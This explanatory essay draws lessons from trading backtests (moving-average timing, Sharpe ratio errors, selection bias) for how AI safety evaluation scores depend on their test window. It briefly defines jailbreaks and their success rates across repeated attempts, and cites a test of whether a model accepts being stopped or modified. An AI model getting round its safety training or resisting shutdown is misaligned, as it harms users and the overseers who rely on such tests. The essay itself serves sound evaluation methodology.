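# How far a result depends on its test window: lessons from trading backtests for AI safety evaluation

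## Backtests, safety evaluations and what a window is

From 1975 to 1999, an investor in large American companies did better by buying shares and keeping them than by owning them only while the price was above its recent average (a simple moving average, or SMA) and otherwise keeping the money in short-term government debt. From 2000 to 2011, a timing rule of the same kind did better than buying and keeping shares. Two people who had each seen only one of these periods could have formed firm and opposite opinions of such rules. The earlier result comes from the finance professor Valeriy Zakamulin, whose work LeCompte summarises in *Net Performance of SMA and Intrinsic Momentum Timing Strategies*. The later one comes from CXO Advisory's *The 2000s*, in a comparison that leaves out trading costs.

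Published AI safety results also cover a limited window. A developer or outside tester puts one set of questions to one version of a model and reports a percentage. Readers may take that percentage as a lasting property of the model, which may sometimes be reasonable. Trading results depend on their dates for identifiable reasons, and it isn't obvious that those reasons carry over to software that answers questions.

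### How a backtest works

A backtest simulates how a trading rule would have performed on past market data. *Week 10*, a set of lecture slides on the subject, lists three ingredients: a rule, a history and a measure of performance. The rules discussed here are timing strategies, which determine when an investor holds an asset. They are usually compared with buy-and-hold, which means owning the asset throughout.

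The fund manager Faber gave a popular version of the moving-average rule in *A Quantitative Approach to Tactical Asset Allocation* (2006). On the last day of each month, the investor averages the last ten month-end prices. If the current price is above the average, she holds shares for the coming month. If it is below, she sells and holds Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. She ignores prices between month-ends.

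Suppose an index of share prices closed the last ten months at 100, 102, 104, 103, 106, 108, 110, 109, 107 and 101. The latest price is below the average of 105, so the investor sells at 101. If the index then drops to 80, she has avoided a loss of about 21%. But if it rises to 107 the next month, the price is above the new average of 105.7, and she has to buy back at 107 what she sold at 101. She has then missed a gain of nearly 6%.

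Needless sales like this are common. Zakamulin, writing for Alpha Architect (2017), estimated that trend-following signals are right about three-quarters of the time. Timing tends to trail buy-and-hold during a long rise, when most of the errors are false alarms that each cost the investor money. It tends to do better than buy-and-hold during a long fall, despite a few mistaken purchases, because the investor is out of the market for most of it. Faber reports that the rule took an investor out of US shares at the end of 2007, before a 51% fall, and concedes that it can lag in a strongly rising market like that of the 1990s.

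Comparing returns alone would be unfair to the timer, who keeps her money in bills about a third of the time and so runs less risk. The standard remedy is the Sharpe ratio: the average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. (The standard deviation measures how widely returns scatter around their average.) Zakamulin's figures for 1950 to 2015 make a convenient example. Buy-and-hold returned 11.64% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 14.43%, while the risk-free rate averaged 4.35%:

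(11.64 − 4.35) / 14.43 = 0.50

He also tested a crossover rule, under which the investor holds shares while a short-run average price is above a longer-run one. It returned 10.94%, with a standard deviation of 10.90%:

(10.94 − 4.35) / 10.90 = 0.60

Zakamulin divides by the standard deviation of the return itself, which makes little difference because the risk-free rate moves much less than share prices. The timer earned less money but got the better score. Even with about 65 years of data, he could not rule out luck as the cause of the gap.

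### The choices behind one number

Each of those ratios comes from running a rule on a particular stretch of history with particular settings, and changing any one of these can change the winner.

The simplest kind of test window is a range of dates, and changing those dates can change the result. *Is it possible to time the market?* (2016), a freefincal blog post summarizing Zakamulin's research, reports that market timing with the ten-month rule appears to succeed from 1970 to 2010 but fails if the test ends after 25 years instead.

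*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes in-sample data, which the researcher used to design the strategy, from out-of-sample data, which she did not. Someone also has to choose the date within the history that separates the two. Zakamulin reports that the p-value of his test (roughly, the chance of seeing so large an advantage if the rule really had none) ranged from virtually 0% to almost 100% depending on that date. Most dates gave a p-value between 15% and 25%, so the extremes are unrepresentative, but a researcher could have chosen a date that produced one.

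The holding horizon, meaning how long the investor keeps a position before measuring its return, matters separately. In the same 1950–2015 data, the timing rules had the better Sharpe ratio over the whole period but lost to buy-and-hold in more than half of all five-year stretches. Their chances of beating buy-and-hold improved as the stretch got longer, so an investor with a five-year horizon effectively needs a different result from one with a forty-year horizon.

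A backtest's result also depends on the asset. Philosophical Economics' *Trend Following In Financial Markets* applied a moving-average rule to the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, from 1963 to 2015. The rule beat buy-and-hold by more than 0.6 percentage points a year. On the six largest member companies with price records back to 1963, it fell well behind buy-and-hold for all except General Electric.

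The evidence on the rule's own settings is more mixed. Faber tried averages of three to twelve months on a portfolio of five asset classes and found that they all worked about equally well, as one would expect if ten months were nothing special. Zakamulin, as summarised by LeCompte, looked for the best length on four stock and bond indexes, and it was ten months for only one of them. Nagy (2024), in *Market Timing Investment Methods on the Budapest Stock Exchange*, tried 4,619 combinations of averages on the Hungarian index. Over 1998 to 2022, 45% of them beat the index before trading costs and 9% did after costs. The combination with the best risk-adjusted return up to 2017 failed to beat the index from 2018 to 2022. Another, which he had picked for robustness, did beat it, though he could not rule out chance. Picking the best of thousands of combinations introduces a bias separate from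 any due to the choice of dates.

Backtests of AI trading systems have often used very short histories. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists nine strategies built on large language models, the kind of AI that produces text. Seven had a stated test period, ranging from three months to two years.

The dates of a backtest matter so much because market conditions come in regimes, which are periods with distinct characteristics, such as a rising or a falling market. Zakamulin (2015), in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Moving Average Trading Strategies*, studied 155 years of data and found strong evidence that the stock market's behaviour changes over time. According to freefincal's account of the study, prices grew more than twice as fast in the later half of the data as in the earlier half,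 and fluctuated less.

A regime can also produce a good result for someone with no skill. CXO Advisory simulated 100 investors who flipped a coin every month from January 2000 to October 2011 to choose between shares and bills. Before costs, 72 of them beat buy-and-hold, because shares did so badly in those years that being out of the market half the time helped. The ten-month rule beat 99 of the 100, so the period may not explain all of that rule's success. Over the longer record that LeCompte describes, the advantage of timing US shares came largely from the severe slumps of 1930–31, 1973–74, 2001–02 and 2007–08, so whether timing looks good in a sub-period depends mostly on whether it includes one of them.

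### What a safety evaluation reports

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model behaves harmfully or could help a person do harm. Testers collect requests or tasks, run the model on them under chosen settings, and score its outputs.

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. If testers send 400 requests for help with crimes and the model declines 380, the rate is 95%. A model that declined everything would score 100%, so testers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. A typical test question asks how to kill a stalled computer process, which sounds violent but is harmless.

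A rate of harmful answers counts replies that contain usable dangerous material. This differs slightly from counting failures to refuse, because a model can fail to refuse and still give an answer too vague or too wrong to help anyone. Testers often add jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get around a model's safety training, and report how many succeed. The result depends on the number of attempts, a setting much like the trading costs in a backtest. If a jailbreak works on a model 1% of the time and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 1% chance of success with one attempt and a 63% chance of at least one success with a hundred.

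Thousands of answers are too many for people to read, so testers commonly use a second AI model, called a judge model, to grade them against written instructions. The score may then change if testers use a different judge, even when the tested model stays the same.

Dangerous capability evaluations measure what a model can do, such as break into a computer network or guide a novice through a risky laboratory procedure, even if it would normally refuse. The score may be the share of tasks the model completes, or the difference in performance between people who work with its help and people who work without it. A low score is reassuring only to the extent that the testers tried hard to get a high one, because more time or better tools might have raised it.

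All of these figures describe a snapshot, which is one fixed version of a model or dataset. A company can release a new snapshot under the same product name. It can also keep the snapshot and change what surrounds it, such as the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, the filters on its output or its access to web search. A user who has read that a model refused 95% of harmful requests may therefore be using a different snapshot or setup from the one tested.

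### Five meanings of "window"

The evaluation window is what a reported AI result covers. The term can mean four different things. Trends in progress add a fifth, which is separate because it involves many models at once.

1. The day of the run. Testers put the same questions to the same snapshot on another date. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even when they are minutes apart. The company may also have altered the machines or software that run the model. An unchanging model without web access has no obvious equivalent of a bull market, and only repeated runs can show whether the date makes any difference.

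2. The model version. Testers examine the March snapshot, and in June the company replaces it. Somebody decided on this change and knows when it happened, whereas nobody schedules a change of regime in a market. Outsiders may be in the dark all the same.

3. The age of the test questions. Once questions are public, they can end up in the training data of later models, and from then on they are in-sample. Jailbreaks age in a different way: developers train models to resist the known ones while attackers invent others. A model could do better every year on an old list of attacks and be no safer against new ones.

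4. The length of observation. Most tests look at a single reply or a short task. People hold conversations that run to hundreds of messages, leave a model working for days, or consult it every evening for months. Some harms, such as a growing emotional dependence, cannot show up in one reply. The nearest thing in finance is the holding horizon.

5. The period of a fitted trend. Here the result is a rate of progress across a series of models. Suppose the best score on some open-ended measure of ability is 1, then 2, 4 and 16 at yearly intervals. Someone who fits the first two years finds a doubling every twelve months. The last year alone gives a doubling every six months, and all three years together give about nine. Nobody has mismeasured a single model, and yet the forecasts drawn from these three rates would soon be far apart.

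A sub-period in a backtest misleads because conditions change over time and the result depends on those conditions. For a window on an AI system, both, one or neither of these might be true. Which of the five windows behave like a sub-period in a backtest?

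## What statistics says about a result from one window

Two test windows can give different results even if nothing changed between them, because market returns and a model's answers are both partly random. Before attributing a gap between windows to a new market regime or an altered model, an evaluator needs to know how large a gap chance alone would produce. Statisticians have worked this out for trading records, and much of their work also applies to AI scores.

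### Short histories

Imagine that a strategy has a true Sharpe ratio, the one an investor would find if she could watch it forever in an unchanging market. A backtest gives an estimate, which misses the true ratio by a random amount. The standard error is the typical size of the miss, and about 95% of estimates land within two standard errors of the truth. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived it under several sets of assumptions. For returns that are independent of one another and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), Bailey and colleagues write it as:

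standard error = √[(1 + SR²/2q) / y]

SR is the true annual Sharpe ratio, q is the number of returns per year and y is the number of years. For a ratio of 0.5 and five years of monthly returns:

√[(1 + 0.25/24) / 5] = 0.45

An investor who measures a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 over five years therefore has a 95% range of roughly −0.4 to 1.4. The strategy's true ratio could be nearly three times what she measured, or it could be negative, which would make Treasury bills the better investment.

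The SR²/2q term is tiny, so the error is about 1/√y and depends almost entirely on the number of years, y. Switching from monthly to daily returns gives about 21 times as many observations but barely changes the error, because the average growth rate over a period depends only on the first and last prices.

If an unchanging strategy runs through two consecutive five-year windows, the difference between its two measured ratios has a standard error of 0.45 × √2, or about 0.64, so the ratios will differ by half a point or more over 40% of the time. If the true ratio is 0.5, chance alone will make the strategy do worse than bills in about 13% of five-year windows, even without a bear market.

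Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2019) calculate in *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* that an investor would need 43 years of history to be 99.9% confident that a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 isn't noise. That level of confidence requires an estimate 3.29 standard errors above zero, so the number of years is (3.29 / 0.5)², or about 43. At the more usual 95% level, it is about 15. They write that for many kinds of asset, researchers have at most a couple of decades of daily data.

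Comparing two strategies can also take decades of data. Paskaramoorthy, van Zyl and Gebbie (2025), in *The bias of IID resampled backtests for rolling-window mean-variance portfolios*, estimate that a researcher needs about 400 months, or 33 years, for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 between two annual Sharpe ratios. Most real differences are smaller. Zakamulin's crossover rule scored 0.60 against 0.50 for buy-and-hold over about 65 years. The rule holds shares most of the time, so its returns move with those of buy-and-hold, which makes a difference easier to detect. If the correlation is 0.75, the standard error of the gap is roughly √(0.5/65), or 0.09. The gap of 0.10 is barely larger, which fits Zakamulin's conclusion that luck could explain it.

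The estimates above are somewhat optimistic, because occasional crashes make the error larger than the bell curve implies. Lo also showed that the common practice of multiplying a monthly ratio by √12 to get an annual one can give the wrong answer when one month's return is correlated with the next. López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference*, write that conclusions from Sharpe ratios are still routinely flawed, and the first fault they list is quoting a ratio without any test of significance.

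The most important assumption here is that there is one true ratio to find. Forty-three years of data reduce the error only if the early years are still relevant to the later ones, and a market may well pass through several regimes in that time. No formula removes the investor's choice between a short window, where the error is large, and a long one, which averages over conditions that may never return.

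### Long holding periods

An investor who plans to hold for five years wants evidence about five-year returns, and fifty years of data contain only ten that don't overlap. Starting a new five-year period every month produces 541 returns from the same data, but these overlap.

But neighbouring periods share 59 of their 60 months. If monthly returns are independent, the returns for two neighbouring periods have a correlation of 0.98, and a single terrible month appears in as many as 60 of the 541 returns. A researcher who treated them all as separate observations would understate the standard error by a factor of about seven. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2018), in *Long-Horizon Predictability*, found that using overlapping returns brings only a marginal benefit. In a typical forecasting problem with 50 years of data and five-year returns, it raises the effective number of observations from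 10 to about 12.

The market-timing results for 1950 to 2015 should be discounted in the same way. The timing rules lost to buy-and-hold in more than half of all five-year stretches, but the record contains only 13 stretches that don't overlap.

Results can also depend on the horizon even when markets don't change. Good and bad years partly cancel, so a steady advantage becomes easier to see over longer periods. A strategy with a constant Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has about a 69% chance of beating Treasury bills over one year, 87% over five years and 99% over twenty. The strategy's edge is the same every year, but someone who found these percentages in a backtest might conclude that it needs time to work.

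Whether dividend yields predict share returns is a harder case, and economists have argued over it for decades. The dividend yield is a year's dividends divided by the share price, so it is high when shares are cheap. Researchers fit a line relating the yield to the return over the next year, then over the next two years, and so on up to five. As the horizon lengthens, the line gets steeper and accounts for more of the variation in returns. Many economists took this as evidence that returns are much more predictable over long horizons than over short ones.

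Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw (2005), in *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*, showed that the same pattern appears when there is nothing to predict. Dividend yields change slowly, with a correlation of about 0.95 between one year's yield and the next. If a year of exceptional returns happens to follow a high yield, the yields in the few years before that were probably high too. The lucky year counts once in the one-year calculation, but it is part of five returns in the five-year calculation, each paired with a high yield, so it counts about five times there. The same coincidence therefore produces a small slope at one year and a large slope at five.

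The three economists then compared this with the historical record from 1926 to 2004, in which the slope was 0.131 at one year and 0.521 at five, about four times as steep. In simulated markets with no predictability, the five-year slope was on average 4.3 times the one-year slope. In theory, the two estimates have a correlation of 94% in such markets, so the five-year estimate adds little evidence to the one-year estimate. When they tested all the horizons jointly, none of the standard predictors was significant even at the 10% level, but two newer ones, which track what companies pay out to shareholders and how companies raise money, were significant.

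Cochrane (2007), in *The Dog That Did Not Bark*, defended the predictability of returns with a different kind of test. When prices are high relative to dividends, the ratio can return to normal only if dividends grow unusually fast or prices fall or grow unusually slowly. If returns are unpredictable, dividend yields must therefore predict dividend growth, and in the American data they don't. Cochrane simulated markets with unpredictable returns and found a return slope as large as the real one about 20% of the time, so the slope alone is weak evidence of predictability. But dividend growth was as hard to predict as it is in the real data in only 1–2% of the simulations.

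He got the same 1–2% from a long-horizon slope, and the way he calculated it matters. He did not measure any five-year or thirty-year returns. He took the one-year slope, b, and the persistence of the dividend yield, φ, and worked out what they imply for the very long run:

b / (1 − ρφ) = 0.097 / (1 − 0.964 × 0.941) ≈ 1

ρ is a constant that depends on the typical dividend yield. A large answer requires both a large b and a large φ. In simulated markets with no predictability, samples with an unusually large b tend to have an unusually small φ, so chance seldom produces both together.

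The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cochrane confirmed that measuring returns directly over one to five years gives little or no advantage over using one-year returns. His stronger result comes from adding facts about dividends and about how persistent yields can be, not from cutting the same years into longer pieces. He also warned that the forecasts do poorly out of sample, which is a reason to be cautious about using them for aggressive market timing. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2020), in *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions*, calculated that the slopes come out too steep in samples of realistic size, and that overlapping data make this worse by up to 20%. After they corrected for this bias, most of the evidence from popular valuation measures disappeared.

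### The best of many tries

So far we have assumed that the strategy was fixed in advance. Researchers usually try several strategies and report the best one, which biases the reported result upward. This bias is called the selection effect.

Sun and Lyuu (2022), in *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting*, give a clean demonstration. They simulated 800 days of prices as a random walk, in which each day's change is independent of everything before it, so that no rule can have an expected profit. Their strategy bought on a fixed day of each month and sold some days later. They searched for the settings that did best over the first 400 days and found a Sharpe ratio of 1.62. Over the next 400 days the same settings scored about −1.02. Prices had happened to rise between certain days of the month, and the search had found those days. (The expected score in the second half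 was zero, so the loss was bad luck on top of the selection effect.)

Bailey and colleagues calculated how good the best of N worthless strategies should look. Each one has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, so over one year its measured ratio is a random draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The expected value of the largest of N independent draws is approximately:

E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

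Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal draw falls below with probability p. For ten strategies:

0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79 = 1.57

A researcher who tries ten worthless strategies on one year of data should expect the best to have a Sharpe ratio of 1.57. A longer backtest shrinks this expected best in proportion to the standard error, so over y years it is E[max] / √y, where E[max] is the one-year value.

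Solving the formula for time gives what Bailey and colleagues call the minimum backtest length. Keeping the expected best of N worthless strategies down to a target Sharpe ratio takes (E[max] / target)² years of data. With a target of 1, ten trials need about 2.5 years. Forty-five trials need five years, because E[max] is then 2.24, or √5. Anyone who tries 45 independent ideas on five years of data should therefore expect the best one to show a Sharpe ratio of about 1, even if all of them are worthless. The requirement grows slowly after that, and 1,000 trials need about 10.6 years.

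Real trials are rarely independent. A rule based on a ten-month moving average and one based on an eleven-month average will buy and sell at nearly the same times, so trying both adds little to the search. Nagy tried 4,619 combinations on the Hungarian index. If they were independent and worthless, the best would have an expected annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.8 over the twenty years to 2017, but because the rules are so similar, the right figure must be lower. Bailey and colleagues accept that their formula is conservative for this reason, and suggest estimating how many independent trials the real ones amount to. Another approach estimates the probability of overfitting by splitting the data many times. A more basic problem is that readers seldom learn how many trials there were.

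Selection also inflates the backtests of strategies that do work. Rej and two colleagues at an investment firm modelled a researcher who has a sound strategy, but whose backtest falls short of the Sharpe ratio her investment committee requires. She adjusts the strategy until the backtest reaches that ratio. They assumed that these adjustments only fit noise and make later performance slightly worse, which they admit may seem pessimistic. If the true Sharpe ratio is 0.3 to 0.5 and the committee requires 0.7, the backtest shows about twice the performance that investors later get. They say this matches their experience.

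Searching through dates with a single strategy can produce the same effect. If a rule with no skill is tested on fifty years of data, split into ten separate five-year windows, the expected best of ten draws is 1.57, which over five years becomes 1.57 / √5, or about 0.7. The expected worst is about −0.7. An enthusiast and a critic who each chose a window to publish could therefore report results about 1.4 apart, even though the rule is worthless and the market never changed. The gap could be slightly larger if they were free to start their windows in any month.

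This lets us check whether a regime effect is real. Chance alone should give the ten ratios a standard deviation of about 0.45. If their actual standard deviation is much larger, something about the windows is affecting the result.

### Error bars on AI scores

For AI tests, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts from the idea that the questions in a test are a random sample from a much larger population of questions that could have been in it. The score then has a standard error, just as an opinion poll does. If each answer simply passes or fails, the standard error is √[p(1 − p)/n], where p is the observed rate and n is the number of questions. A model that refuses 95% of 400 harmful requests has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points. (A test with no failures at all needs a different method, one that puts an upper bound on the rate.)

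The formula requires the questions to be independent, and often they are not. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation between scores within a group. On DROP the clustered error was 1.34 points and the simple one 0.44, so the 9,622 questions gave about as much information as roughly 1,000 independent ones. The clustered error was 1.9 times the simple one on MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, but only 1.1 times on RACE-H, another reading test. As with overlapping five-year returns, the data have more rows than separate pieces of information.

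Safety tests also contain observations that aren't independent, because testers often ask the same thing in several wordings. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used 180 questions to measure whether a model accepts being stopped or modified. Each of 30 underlying questions appeared in six paraphrases, so Kaplan treated the 30 as the independent units.

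Even a clustered standard error covers only the choice of questions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied testers' other choices, such as the wording of the instructions and which judge model does the grading. In applications to safety and to political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% too small, so the real ones were two to three times as large. On 141 answers from a safety test called AILuminate, terms involving the judge model accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the instructions, taken alone, accounted for less than 0.5%.

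Asking more questions doesn't reduce this kind of error. In a simulation by Messing, one judge model with one set of instructions compared pairs of chatbot answers. With 2,000 comparisons, the supposed 95% interval contained the right value only 78% of the time, worse than with 100 comparisons. The larger sample narrowed the interval, but the interval was centered on a figure that was off because of the choice of judge.

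Kaplan, by contrast, found that most of the noise came from the tested model's own variability and little from the judge. The two results are compatible because Messing examined how much a score depends on the choice of judge, whereas Kaplan used the same judge before and after a change to the model. A consistent bias in the judge cancels out in that comparison. For example, if a lenient judge understates the failure rate by five points in both March and June, both published rates are too low, but the difference between them is unaffected.

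The expected-maximum formula also applies to AI scores. Messing gives the example of Meta, which privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and published only the best score. The best score among 27 equally good variants is expected to be about two standard deviations above their true level. Messing projects that this would add 10 points on the site's rating scale at a typical number of votes. It would add 41 points if one judge model with one set of instructions replaced the human voters, and 7 if the scores were averaged over three judge models and five sets of instructions. Real variants differ in quality, so some of the top variant's lead may reflect better quality.

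### Spreading questions over several windows

The same reasoning extends to windows. Suppose that a model's failure rate varies from one window to another, where a window might be a run date, a model version or a set of questions. Testers examine W windows and ask n questions in each. Every window's score then has two errors. One comes from the window, which may be a good or a bad one, and the other from the particular questions and answers within it. Averaging divides the variance (the square of the standard error) that comes from windows by W, and the variance that comes from questions and answers by the total number of questions, nW:

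variance of the score = (between-window variance) / W + (within-window variance) / (nW)

Take a hypothetical model with an average failure rate of 10% and a between-window standard deviation of 5 points. The within-window variance is about 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. With 1,000 questions in a single window, the standard error is:

√(0.05² + 0.09/1,000) = 0.051

That is 5.1 points. With 200 questions in each of five windows, the total is still 1,000, but the standard error falls by more than half, to 2.4 points:

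√(0.05²/5 + 0.09/1,000) = 0.024

A tester who ignored the variation between windows would report an error of 0.9 points in both cases. With a single window, she would publish a range of about 8% to 12%, when the correct range is roughly 0% to 20%. Even if she asked a million questions in that one window, the error would still be 5 points.

The example depends heavily on the assumed 5 points. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for smaller values.

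| Between-window standard deviation | 1,000 questions in one window | 200 in each of five windows | 50 in each of twenty windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 point | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 points | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 5 points | 5.1 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

If failure rates barely differ between windows, testing in five windows adds little over testing in one. The error from sampling questions and the error from the choice of window are equal when the standard deviation between windows is about 0.9 points for a test of 1,000 questions, and 3 points for a test of 100. Covering only one window therefore affects large tests most.

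The formula holds only under conditions that real tests may not meet. The windows have to be independent and a fair sample of the windows the reader cares about. Five consecutive days under the same model version count as five windows for a claim about days, but only one for a claim about versions. Each window also needs new questions, because if every window repeats the same 200, adding windows doesn't reduce the error from choosing those 200. Repeating them is better for detecting a change, since their difficulty then largely cancels when windows are compared. Finally, the average has to be worth knowing. If a model is steadily getting worse, its average over the past year is a poor guide to next month.

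Even without a trend, a user who will rely on the model in one future window is exposed to the full variation of that window. In the example, five windows are enough to estimate the long-run average to within 2.4 points, but a forecast for the next window has an error of about 5.6 points.

A single window gives no information about the between-window variance, and a few windows give only a rough estimate. If testers measure a standard deviation of 5 points across five windows, the 95% range for the true value runs from about 3 to 14 points.

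Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a formula of this kind on real AI scores, with groups of related questions in place of dates. One test used GSM-Symbolic, which generates many school mathematics problems from each template by changing details such as the numbers. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With 100 problems from ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% interval contained the right value about half the time. Qiu predicted from separate pilot data that using ten templates instead of 100 would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49, and the measured figure was 3.52.

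SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software repairs from 12 code repositories. There, by contrast, only about 3% of the variance in a typical AI system's results lay between repositories. Drawing 40 tasks from two repositories raised the standard deviation to 9.0 points, from 7.1 when tasks were picked at random. Drawing them from eight made it slightly smaller than random picking did. Much of the repositories' small effect came from some having harder tasks than others.

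Both tests have groups, but an outsider could not have guessed from their design that grouping would matter much more in one than in the other. On SWE-bench, Qiu could predict the effect of grouping for a typical new system from the published results of only three earlier systems, though individual systems varied a good deal. Predicting the effect of run dates and model versions in the same way would require a record of repeated tests.

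## Timing rules tested on long market histories

Monthly American share prices go back to the 1850s, so a researcher can test one timing rule on more than 150 years of data and split that record into sub-periods longer than most investors' careers. Some rules have worked in only part of such a record, and others in most of it.

### Trend rules and a few severe slumps

Zakamulin's study covers the S&P Composite, an index of large American companies, from January 1860 to December 2014. He tested several kinds of moving average and chose their settings from earlier prices only, so the results are out-of-sample. When he divided the record in two, the rules beat the market in the earlier part, as freefincal reports, but he found no statistically significant evidence that they did in the later part. Rising phases were also almost twice as long relative to falling ones in the later part as in the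 earlier part.

A rule with a small, constant advantage would often show a significant gain in the earlier half of the record but not in the later half, though the rules may also have stopped working. For illustration, suppose that timing raises the Sharpe ratio by 0.10 in both halves. If each half lasts about 77 years and the rule's returns have a correlation of 0.75 with buy-and-hold returns, the standard error of the gain is √(0.5/77), or 0.08. A one-sided test at the 5% level would then detect the gain in a given half only about 34% of the time. The chance of detecting it in the earlier half and missing it in the later one is 0.34 × 0.66, or about 22%.

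Zakamulin and Giner (2022), in *Time series momentum in the US stock market*, built a theoretical model of trend following and also concluded that tests of its profitability have low power, so they often miss a real advantage. They present compelling evidence of short-term momentum in the S&P Composite, a tendency for recent gains or losses to continue. CXO Advisory reports that their optimised momentum rule had a monthly Sharpe ratio 30% higher than buy-and-hold on data from 1857 to 2018. That figure excludes trading costs, and some of the improvement may be a selection effect because they tuned the rule.

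Trading costs matter a good deal. Zakamulin (2014), in *The real-life performance of market timing*, assumes a cost of 0.5% for each purchase or sale of shares and 0.1% for bonds. Zakamulin tested the moving-average rule and a momentum rule, which holds an index if its price has risen over a set number of months, on two American share indexes and two government bond indexes with data from 1926 to 2012. According to LeCompte, three of the eight combinations of rule and index had a better Sharpe ratio than buy-and-hold from 1930 to 2012, by 10% to 12%. Zakamulin also simulated many artificial histories with the statistical features of the real one. In those, only two combinations reliably beat buy-and-hold, by 7% and 8%. He judged the published performance of such rules to be "highly overstated, to say the least".

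The investor in these simulations would have done better to stay in the market in about 80% of the intervals between a sale and the next purchase, so her profits have to come from the other 20%. In the real record for American shares, her profits came mostly from four severe slumps in 83 years. If slumps that severe occur at random and at that rate, a ten-year window has about a 62% chance of containing none, and a 25-year window about a 30% chance. The rule would then fail in many windows even if the market's underlying behaviour never changed.

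Test windows with very different start dates can give the same result because they include the same few slumps. According to freefincal, the ten-month rule looks successful over 1900–2010, 1970–2010 and 1990–2010. All three windows end in 2010 and so include the slumps of 2001–02 and 2007–08. The rule fails over the 25 years from 1970, which include only the slump of 1973–74.

How much the test window matters also depends on the investor's goal. Faber's decade-by-decade results for American shares since 1900, quoted by freefincal, show the ten-month rule ahead on return in about half of the decades and on risk-adjusted return in about two-thirds. The rule reduced the drawdown, the largest fall from a peak, in all but two decades. An investor seeking smaller losses could therefore have relied on a test from almost any decade, but one seeking higher returns could not.

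Results can also be consistent across sub-periods because of an error in the backtest. A 2015 paper by Paskalis Glabadanidis reported extraordinarily good returns from a moving-average strategy. Zakamulin (2018), in *Revisiting the Profitability of Market Timing with Moving Averages*, traced them to look-ahead bias, meaning that the simulated investor traded on information a real one would not yet have had. This bias can inflate returns in every sub-period, so dividing the record would not expose it.

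### When "expensive" becomes normal

*Market Timing* (Asness, Ilmanen and Maloney, 2017) examines valuation rules, which, unlike trend rules, depend on whether shares are cheap. The investor holds more shares than usual when prices are low relative to company earnings or a similar measure, and fewer when they are high. Over 115 years of American data, valuation timing beat buy-and-hold, but it did worse than buy-and-hold in the second half of that period.

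The three attribute this to a drift in valuations. An investor can only judge today's price-to-earnings ratio against past ratios, and the ratio was often high in later decades by earlier standards. Suppose it averages 15 for fifty years and 20 for the next fifty. An investor who remembers the 15 will think shares are expensive for most of the later period. If she therefore holds 80% of her usual amount, and shares return five percentage points a year more than bills, her caution lowers her return by one point a year. She may judge the ups and downs around 20 quite well and still earn less than someone who ignores valuations.

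An analyst who looks back over the whole century doesn't make this mistake, because she knows that 20 turned out to be ordinary. Her in-sample results will therefore look better than anything an investor could have earned at the time. Asness and colleagues set out to explain this kind of gap, in which the long-horizon evidence was encouraging in-sample but the out-of-sample results were weak, though they pointed in the right direction.

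They recommend timing the market only a little, because a long upward drift in valuations costs an investor less if she makes small adjustments around her normal holding. They also recommend adding momentum. Expensive markets can keep rising for years, so an investor who waits to sell until prices are high and have begun to fall will avoid some premature sales. Momentum can also keep her from buying a cheap market too early. She still can't tell from momentum whether a high valuation is a mispricing or a new normal.

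All three worked at AQR Capital Management, a company that sells funds using value and momentum signals, so the advice also suits its business.

### Hundreds of strategies at once

Dimensional's *We Found 30 Timing Strategies that “Worked”—and 690 that Didn’t* simulates 720 ways to move in and out of four investments: shares in general, small companies, cheap companies and highly profitable ones. The strategies used valuation, momentum or mean reversion (the tendency of extreme returns to fade) in the United States, other developed countries and emerging markets. The American data start in 1927, or 1963 for profitability, the others start in 1990 and 1994, and all end in December 2022. Before trading costs and taxes, 30 strategies reliably beat staying invested, and the vast majority of the 720 did worse. Dimensional sells funds that stay invested, so this conclusion suits its business.

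The best rule was for shares in developed countries outside the United States. At the end of each year, the investor compares the market's ratio of price to book value (roughly, what companies own minus what they owe) with its values over the previous ten years. If the ratio is in the top fifth, she moves into Treasury bills, and she returns to shares once the ratio drops below the median. From 2001 to 2022 the rule beat buy-and-hold by 5.5 percentage points a year, because she held bills during the downturns of 2001, 2008 and 2022.

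Dimensional then changed one setting at a time. Changing how often the investor acts, or how high the ratio must be before she sells, cut the advantage by more than half and left it statistically unreliable. The strategy also failed to time the share market in other regions. If high valuations predicted falls in a way an investor could use, checking them monthly instead of yearly should not have made so much difference. More likely, the original settings happened to suit three downturns.

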